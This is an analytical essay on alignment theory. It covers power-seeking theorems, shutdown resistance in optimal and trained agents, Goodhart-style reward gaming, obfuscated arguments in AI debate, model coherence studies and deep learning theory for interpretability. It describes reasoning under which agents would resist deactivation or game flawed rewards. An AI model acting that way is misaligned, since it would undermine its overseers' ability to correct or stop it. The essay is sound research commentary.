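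An agent at a fork can go left to state A, or go right and choose between states B and C. It then stays in the state it reaches forever. The agent is patient, so only the reward of that final state matters. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going left is therefore optimal one time in three, and going right two times in three.

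The theorem is more general because it does not require rewards to be drawn independently. The numbers in any reward function, such as 5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, can be reassigned to the states in different ways. Whenever an assignment gives A the highest reward, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right optimal. Going right is therefore optimal in at least as many assignments as going left. Turner and colleagues say that a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, for every set of numbers, it is true in at least as many assignments as its opposite.

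They define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent can obtain from it, taken over a range of reward functions and excluding the reward of the state itself. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can only reach A gets ½ on average, while one that can choose between B and C gets the larger of two draws, which averages ⅔. Going right therefore gives the agent more power, and is also optimal for most goals.

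More options make the tendency stronger. With k final states on the right, going right is optimal in a fraction k/(k + 1) of cases, which is 99.9% for a thousand states. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost remains in a single "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's score. Designers often represent shutdown the same way, as a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

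### How much of this depends on optimality

The proof covers only exactly optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to generalize.

In the small example, optimality matters very little. Suppose the agent reaches the best final state 80% of the time, the second best 15% and the worst 5%. Averaged over the six ways of assigning the rewards, it reaches each state one time in three, so it still goes to the right two times in three. The same is true of an agent that picks a final state at random, or one that always picks the worst. The result comes from the symmetry between the states and the decision to count all six assignments equally.

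However, the agent needs foresight. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward of the next state. Each direction has one such state, so the agent is equally likely to go left or right.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli built on this symmetry in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They replaced optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a parameter can redirect the agent from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. In one of their examples, which has no rewards, a rule receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five of the six numbers. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so their theorem does not apply to it.

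Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose a robot that learned its goal in a warehouse where nobody ever switched it off now faces shutdown for the first time. Its training rewards are compatible with many different goals, because they leave open how much it values being off or being in rooms it has never visited. If one of these goals favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a new state where the robot could remain produces a goal that fits the training data equally well and favours staying on. Staying on also has an advantage because the robot can collect the new state's reward repeatedly, but the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a positive reward at every step adds up to 100 times a single reward of the same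 size.

These extensions make the optimality idealization much less of a problem for the power-seeking theorems, but the theorems still depend on assumptions about goals. Even Krakovna and Kramár have to assume that training gives the agent a goal, and that no process favours goals that would lead it to accept shutdown. Developers may well train systems to accept shutdown, and Turner and colleagues themselves point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

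### Turner's doubts about his own theorem

Turner doubted the framework early on. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he said that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a transformative AI. *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and argues that reinforcement learning does not usually create agents that want reward.

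The essay compares two kinds of learning. Value iteration, a textbook algorithm, keeps a table of the estimated value of every state and repeatedly passes these values back to neighbouring states. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, an agent following the table would eventually go there. Proofs that such algorithms reach an optimal policy rely on this complete propagation of value. A real-world agent cannot try everything, because it would soon destroy itself. In the methods Turner discusses, reward instead strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that people reward for putting rubbish in a bin will then come to care about rubbish and bins, and may have no interest in the button that delivers the reward.

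If Turner is right, more training does not bring these agents closer to maximizing reward, so the theorem's reward functions are a poor guide to their goals. However, he limits the claim to one class of algorithms and says he had not analysed systems that start as pretrained language models. The text used to pretrain such models discusses reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen representations of reward that they already have. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

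In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner says he "misdirected thousands of hours" proving power-seeking theorems, and calls his two papers irrelevant counting arguments. The essay quotes an objection by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who compare such arguments to a false prediction that networks will overfit. Suppose a network is trained to answer yes or no on 1,000 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. The training data fit 2^64,536 functions, and nearly all of these are right on only about half of the other inputs. Networks often generalize anyway because gradient descent does not choose at random among the functions that fit, so counting those functions wrongly suggests that networks never generalize.

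This comparison shows that "training will probably produce a goal that favours power" does not follow from "most goals favour power". That inference also requires knowing which goals training tends to produce. The comparison does not refute the theorem, which covers only what is optimal under most reward functions.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Even an agent that would benefit from power may not pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments that power-seeking AI threatens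 human survival need the third claim, but their defenders often argue only for the first.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not always try to destroy their competitors.

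One reply is that AI systems may lack such scruples, since training often rewards the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a system that was rewarded for the height of a red block's top and turned the block upright. Another learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests. He thinks these systems are too simple to support a prediction of catastrophe. To illustrate how much better language models understand instructions, he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize the harm when asked about it, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI system would do during a long task in which nobody asks.

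In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad had already challenged the theorems, and other philosophers have tried to work out what they can establish. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumental rationality alone would favour for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He considers these weak support for predictions of catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

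*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim often predicts little. In many situations, no option gives the agent more power than the others in any sense that matters for all goals. For example, one option might offer more money and another more allies. The prediction becomes more informative when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power includes the advantages of all the others. Thorstad's bank example still holds, since an agent can refuse power it could use, but the argument suggests that ordinary situations are a poor test of what an agent would do with an extreme opportunity.

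### Optimizing an imperfect measure

The theorems about power concern what agents with arbitrary goals do. Other results concern what happens as an agent with almost the right goal optimizes harder. A measure that people use as a target tends to stop being a good measure, a problem usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* gives learned reward functions as an example, since they may overlook side effects.

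Suppose the measured score of a plan is its true value plus an independent error. True values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimizer searches through many plans for one with a high score. The table shows the average true value of a plan with a given score in two cases: when the errors follow the same bell curve, and when they follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

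| Measured score | True value, bell-curve errors | True value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With bell-curve errors, a plan's true value is on average half its score. But when the errors are Cauchy, a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error, so the highest-scoring plan is about as good as one chosen at random. High-scoring plans are also easy to find, since about one plan in thirty scores above 10, compared with about one in a trillion with bell-curve errors.

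Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a related result for language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers commonly train a model to score well on a learned reward while penalizing it for moving far from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward under this penalty without being any more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, strong optimization makes the model more useful. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they warned that future ones might not.

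In this case, the idealization of strong optimization is useful because tests of weaker optimizers may not show how stronger ones will behave. In the Cauchy column, a score of 2 corresponds to a better-than-average plan, which looks like evidence that more optimization will help. But the prediction for strong optimizers depends on the rarest errors, and a small sample contains hardly any of them. The calculation assumes that errors are independent of true value, which may fail if the most harmful plans are the ones that people misjudge most.

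### Optimal play in debate

Assuming optimal agents can also make a safety method look better than it is. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know far more than they do. In a mathematical version, they showed that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can check only short arguments can decide any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took.

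The method narrows the dispute to a single step that the judge can check. Suppose one debater presents an argument with about a million steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is left.

Experiments with human debaters exposed a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which half of the argument contains the mistake. Guessing in every round would find the mistake about once in a million attempts. A debater with unlimited computation could check every step, so the problem disappears in the limit that the original guarantee assumes.

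*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, introduces a different protocol. It proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the argument meets certain stability conditions. Roughly, tiny changes in how likely each step is must not change the argument's conclusion. This guarantee covers debaters with limited computation, so it could apply to real ones. It still assumes that the debaters try to win, and Turner lists debate among the methods that presuppose an AI motivated by its training signal.

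### When being close to the ideal is enough

Debate shows that a slight shortage of computation can remove most of the benefit of an ideal. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel examines the general question of whether getting closer to an ideal does any good if nobody reaches it. Her ideal is perfect rationality, which requires degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability.

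Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. They would lose 20 cents either way. Lowering both figures to 55% halves the loss. Lowering them to 50% eliminates it and also improves accuracy, because the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains. But the person could also become coherent by moving to 90% and 10%, and if it then stayed dry, the sum would rise to 1.62. Becoming coherent can therefore reduce accuracy, which fits Staffel's argument that approaching the ideal brings more and more of its benefits if one approaches it in the right way.

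The agent at the fork is a favourable case. Suppose it always gets within ε of the best available reward, and the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the best rewards on the two sides differ by more than ε, the agent must go the same way as an optimal agent. Otherwise it may go either way.

| Shortfall ε | Must go right | Must go left | May go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
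| 0.01 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4% | 75% |

Nearly optimal agents therefore behave nearly like optimal ones here. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), similarly proves that if one state gives an optimal agent more power than another, it also gives more power to an agent with a small enough shortfall. In the example, the optimal agent's power is 0.67 on the right and 0.5 on the left. An agent that loses at most 0.1 still has more power on the right (at least 0.57) than on the left (at most 0.5).

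These results measure how close an agent is to the ideal by the reward it obtains. Closeness in single decisions guarantees much less. An agent that makes the right choice 99% of the time will complete a thousand-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts if a single mistake ruins the task. Getting closer to the ideal in one respect can also do harm if another fault remains, which economists call the problem of the second best. In the Cauchy example, an agent that searches better but keeps the same flawed measure ends up with worse plans.

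### Whether more capable models act more coherently

If AI systems approach the ideal of a coherent optimizer, more capable models should be more consistent in what they pursue. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that fails erratically has high variance. They call the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance its incoherence.

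They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts at the same task than in shorter ones. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time they asked it about being disconnected, a situation in which the power-seeking theorems predict resistance.

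Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the minimum of a simple function. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance. These networks seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

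Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as a fraction of the error, so it can rise even while a model gets closer to the ideal.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

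The larger model is less biased and less erratic, yet its incoherence has more than doubled. Similarly, the larger imitation optimizers came closer to the minimum, but variance made up a greater share of their remaining error. These results therefore indicate what kind of errors remain, but they do not show that capable models are moving away from optimal behaviour.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Bias is clearly defined only for tasks with a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mistake in the goal. They expect that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other errors but not that one. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. An agent can rarely do this when its actions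 are irreversible, but it may be able to check a plan several times before acting.

Hägele and colleagues argue that coherence might be hard to achieve because optimizers make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. This argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments that Turner rejected.

Other evidence points towards more coherence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could fit their answers. The fit was better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences like the fruit trader's. The two studies are compatible, because a model can have consistent preferences when it answers short questions and still act erratically over a long task. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies. To find out whether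 the newer models are approaching the ideal, researchers could repeat the long tasks with them and report bias and variance separately, including on tasks where the reward is deliberately slightly wrong. If variance fell steadily but the bias from the wrong reward did not, that would mean the models were getting better at optimizing the wrong goal.

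## How to choose a limit in theory meant to inform alignment

Predicting what an AI system will pursue requires knowing what training tends to produce, and deep learning theory is supposed to explain that. Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and give safety as one reason to build it. They argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe, and that people who oversee AI systems need a theory they themselves can follow.

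Simon and colleagues also suggest that theory could aid safety by supporting mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers in this field look for features and for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space and that only a few features are active at once. Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics could establish when such assumptions hold and why circuits form during training.

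### A sceptical review and a partial reversal

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), the LessWrong writer LawrenceC objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained things that experimenters already knew. He counts scaling rules such as muP as an exception, but says researchers can also find them by experiment or with simple toy models. Engineers had told him that academic theory was no use to them in building language models.

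His second objection is more relevant to safety. Learning mechanics describes averages over many weights and examples, and he thinks it offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". Someone auditing a model for deception needs to understand that model's algorithms. A commenter concluded from the weak results that theorists should study data instead. LawrenceC replied that the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalize from any amount of data.

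Within days he published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated infinite width mainly with the kernel limit, but after talking with the researchers Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni, he went back to the mean-field papers, in which networks learn features. He had also thought of muP as one brilliant person's invention. After reading the work that led to Tensor Programs, he concluded that the field had made cumulative progress and that experiments had confirmed some of its predictions. He now recommends this literature to mathematically inclined newcomers.

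His objection about safety remained after the reversal. In the comments, he agreed that muP by itself has no bearing on safety and said he had cited it only to rebut the claim that theory has no successes. He also still thought it was far from established that theory would explain why networks generalize or which features they learn.

Vaintrob thinks the demand for applications came too early. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, he imagines people who fear that the sun will destroy the Earth and know only early twentieth-century physics. They can model the sun as a black body, solve the hydrogen atom, and use Newtonian mechanics for some questions and relativity for others. None of these explains the sun, but physicists who kept improving them eventually arrived at the standard model of particle physics. Vaintrob sees infinite-width limits and solved toy tasks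 as similar pieces of a future theory.

LawrenceC replied that those physicists were in a much better position. By the 1930s they knew what the sun consists of, and that turning four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus releases about 0.7% of their mass as energy. The sun's hydrogen could sustain its present brightness for roughly 70 billion years, so they had a rough answer to one part of the question. Deep learning has scaling laws but no comparable account of how training produces capable systems. LawrenceC favours more research on theory, but he wants any ambitious theory to offer a new insight as clear as relativity. Vaintrob's candidate for such an insight is that theorists had been expanding around a trivial limit, the kernel limit, when nontrivial ones were available.

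### What the kernel limit hides

A 2021 Alignment Forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, points out that features are frozen in the kernel limit, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist by chance before training. A theorist who relied on this limit would conclude that networks have no learned features for interpretability researchers to find.

In the comments, johnswentworth objected that features need not be single neurons. Tiny changes in many neurons could add up to a large change along one direction, which is how the output changes. This happens in the linear model with one input. In the kernel scaling, with n = 10,000, each hidden value changes by only 0.005. But the sum of the hidden values divided by √n, which measures the layer along the direction of the initial output weights, goes from 0 to 0.5 at any large width. Along a typical direction, the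 change is only about 0.5/√n.

An interpretability researcher would learn little from that direction, however, because its value is half the network's output throughout training. Measuring it would reveal the network's answer rather than an intermediate step towards it.

The post's writer conceded that some directions change and weakened the claim to say that the kernel limit allows the least possible transfer between tasks. In that limit, a network that has learned to use eyes in one task benefits in another only if eyes count towards the answer in the same way. If the sign of the new target is reversed, the earlier learning becomes a handicap. The writer also cited a study in which finite networks' own kernels were less accurate than the networks by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on part of ImageNet. This moved johnswentworth moderately towards the post's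 view.

Another commenter asked whether the kernel limit might still favour simple functions. The writer answered that this could mean either that the functions many random networks compute are all simple, or that every simple function is computed by many random networks. Mathematicians had proved only the first, but a learner also needs the second to learn every simple function from little data.

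### How the mean-field limit generalizes

In mean-field theory, each neuron responds to a background that all the neurons produce together. In *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan compare the neuron to a bakery and the background to the economy. The bakery depends on the economy, which is made up of many such businesses and hardly changes if one closes. Requiring the neurons and the background to be consistent with each other is often enough to determine the whole system.

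The one-input model gives a simple example if we replace gradient descent with Bayesian learning, which is easier to analyse. We draw many networks whose weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep only those whose output is close to 1. If the output is divided by n, the neurons of the remaining wide networks behave like independent draws from a distribution proportional to

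exp(−a²/2 − w²/2 + taw)

The background is the number t, which makes a neuron's two weights more likely to have the same sign. The average of aw under this distribution is t/(1 − t²), which must equal the output of 1, so t = 0.618. The average of a² + w², which determines the kernel, is then 3.24, compared with 2 before learning. In the kernel scaling, the average of aw only needs to be 1/√n, so t goes to zero as n grows and the neurons keep their original distribution.

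The two scalings also differ in how many random networks already give the right answer, which here is an output of at least 1. In the kernel scaling, about 16% of wide networks do. In the mean-field scaling, the fraction shrinks roughly as e^(−0.377n), where n is the number of neurons. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) calls this decay rate per neuron the reduced entropy and uses it to measure a function's complexity.

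They prove that, at a fixed depth, the infinite mean-field network can learn a target from a moderate number of examples exactly when a network of moderate width can compute it. The inputs are strings of d bits, and "moderate" means at most polynomial in d. To show that a learnable target can be computed by such a network, they select a moderate number of neurons from the infinite network that together nearly match its output on every input. To show the converse, they fill a wide network with many slightly varied copies of each neuron in a small one. Because the small network has few distinct neurons to copy, the number of examples needed stays moderate. If a simple function is one that a small network can compute, this result supplies much of what the 2021 post found missing.

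The kernel limit does much worse. Suppose the target is whether the number of 1s among ten particular bits of a 100-bit input is even or odd. About ten hidden neurons can compute this. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose the ten bits, so identifying one takes 44 bits of information. But a fully connected network's kernel treats all the choices alike, so by the earlier counting argument it would need more than ten trillion examples.

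Trained networks may be able to do less than the theorem implies, because gradient descent also has great difficulty learning such targets when they involve many bits. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds their Bayesian solutions or that the constants in their bounds are practical. The exponents of the polynomials also depend on depth.

### Recovering the circuit for modular addition

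Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours. Small networks that train on part of the addition table often memorize it first and learn to answer the other questions only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a network and found a circuit that represents numbers as angles. It scores each candidate answer c by adding up terms such as

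cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for several whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

According to Vaintrob and Greenspan, mean-field theory would have led to this trigonometric method even if Nanda had not found it. They cite Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who derived the angles from the distribution of the neurons' weights at infinite width. Experiments with wide finite networks closely matched the theory, which also predicts how much of the table a Bayesian learner needs before it switches from memorizing to generalizing.

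Vaintrob and Greenspan say that in known regimes the kernel limit only memorizes, and a symmetry argument explains why. If the input has one entry for each possible value of a and one for each value of b, a fully connected network's kernel depends only on how many numbers two questions have in common, so 3 + 5 is as similar to 3 + 90 as to 3 + 6. Apart from its mean, the target lies in a space of (p − 1)² patterns that all have the same eigenvalue. With p = 113 and training on 30% of the table, the kernel can capture on average at most 31% of the target's variance over the whole table, about as much as memorizing would. A feature-learning network also starts with no information about the order of the numbers, but it can learn a useful arrangement from the training answers.

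This is strong evidence against using the kernel limit to study circuits like this one. The evidence that theorists can use mean-field theory to discover circuits is weaker, because they already knew the answer here and the network had only one hidden layer. A harder test would be to derive a circuit before anyone finds it in a trained network.

Vaintrob and Greenspan prefer to ask which limit describes a particular mechanism. Recognizing handwritten digits, for instance, looks more like kernel learning. They think it makes no sense to ask whether a real model is in the mean-field or the kernel regime, because that distinction applies only to infinite networks.

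One of their experiments shows how to check this. They trained a wide network on a simple task with two inputs, then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each in response to the finished network. Together, the new neurons had almost the same distribution as the original ones and a very similar loss. When they used a background network closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not match its neurons.

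### Infinite data instead of infinite width

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses a different limit, keeping the network's size fixed while the number of training examples m grows. It is a theory of Bayesian statistics that covers models in which many parameter settings give the same function. AXRP's *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) discusses its possible benefits for alignment. Simon and colleagues say its supporters want to understand training as a series of phase transitions, which could help explain when circuits form.

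If a model with two parameters outputs their product, aw, and the correct output is 0, the loss (aw)² is zero along two crossing lines, a = 0 and w = 0. With a and w spread evenly between −1 and 1, 5.6% of settings have a loss below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for the loss a² + w², which is zero at only one point. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the first fraction falls roughly as ε^(1/2) and the second as ε. The exponent is called the learning coefficient, λ. In ordinary statistical models it equals half the number of parameters, which would be 1 here, but the crossing lines reduce it to ½.

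After m examples, the logarithm of a region's posterior probability is, up to a term that all regions share,

−mL − λ ln m + smaller terms

where L is the lowest loss in the region. Regions with low λ therefore dominate in the limit of infinite data, as *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* explains.

Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed about whether this applies to networks with more parameters than examples. A critic who was working with Vaintrob called the infinite-data limit the opposite of that situation and a strange way to study generalization, because generalizing means guessing correctly after little data. The critic expected networks to start generalizing before the first two terms outweigh the "smaller" ones, and was most confident of this for very wide networks. The critic also doubted that the weights that compute a given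 function form a small region around one point, as the local analysis suggests.

A defender answered that the theory is mainly about finite m. The loss on a particular dataset differs from the average loss over all possible data, but the theory shows how the geometry of the average loss still governs generalization. In Watanabe's examples, these effects do not require an enormous m. The defender agreed that the smaller terms could matter, but said the same is true of many successful approximations in science, and that only experiments can establish when one is valid. The critic thought theorists could also estimate the terms or work out particular cases.

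The number of examples needed for a solution with lower λ to win depends heavily on the size of the smaller terms. Suppose one solution's λ is lower by 10, but the smaller terms favour its rival by 100. The first solution wins once 10 ln m exceeds 100, at about 22,000 examples. If the smaller terms favour the rival by 300, it takes about 10¹³ examples. Terms of that size are plausible in wide networks, since an output of 1 in the mean-field example has a prior penalty of 377 for a thousand neurons, regardless of the amount of data. This supports the critic's view of very wide networks but leaves the question open for networks of ordinary size.

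The two sides agreed on more than the argument suggests. The defender thought only that the theory shows why Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize badly, not that it explains why gradient descent generalizes. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that the theory is right for any fixed network once there is enough data, but objects to building the whole language of Bayesian learning around that limit.

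### Choosing a limit for circuit formation

*thoughts on learning mechanics* illustrates the choice of limit with an object falling through air. Taking its density to infinity gives free fall, which suits a rock, while taking its density to zero gives almost no acceleration, which suits a beach ball. The right limit is less obvious for a neural network, but theorists can ask whether the phenomenon of concern still occurs in the limit, how large the errors are, which ratios stay fixed, and what observation would make them abandon the limit.

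Circuit formation is a useful test case for safety because an auditor who examines a model before a circuit forms may learn little about its later behaviour. In the kernel limit, the circuit for modular addition never forms, so seeing a network answer most unseen questions correctly is reason to drop that limit. The Bayesian mean-field limit includes the switch to the circuit, and its predictions agree with finite networks. But it has no training steps, so it can predict how much data the circuit requires but not when the circuit will appear during training. Predicting the timing would require a mean-field theory of gradient descent, such as Bordelon and Pehlevan's.

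The size of the network relative to its data also favours the large-width limit here. With p = 113, the table has 12,769 questions, while a network with 512 hidden neurons has about 174,000 weights. Using singular learning theory instead would require showing that its smaller terms are negligible with so few examples. To test this, one could estimate the posterior probabilities of the memorizing and generalizing solutions at several training-set sizes m. If both solutions fit the data equally well and the theory's leading terms dominate, the difference between their log probabilities should be linear in ln m.

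Researchers need a different check for language models, because developers add training text as they widen the model. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, would be a good circuit to test. Researchers could train transformers of several widths with muP and record how many tokens each processes before induction heads appear. If that number settles as width grows, the usual feature-learning limit is a reasonable choice. If it keeps changing but the number of tokens per neuron settles, they need a limit in which data and width grow together.

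The mean-field limit may miss circuits that depend on a few particular neurons, because it describes the population as a whole. Researchers could test for such circuits by deleting a random half of a layer's neurons and doubling the outgoing weights of the rest. A circuit spread over many similar neurons should survive in a wide layer, while one that relies on a handful would usually break. An auditor looking for a hidden mechanism that depends on so few neurons could not rely on mean-field theory.
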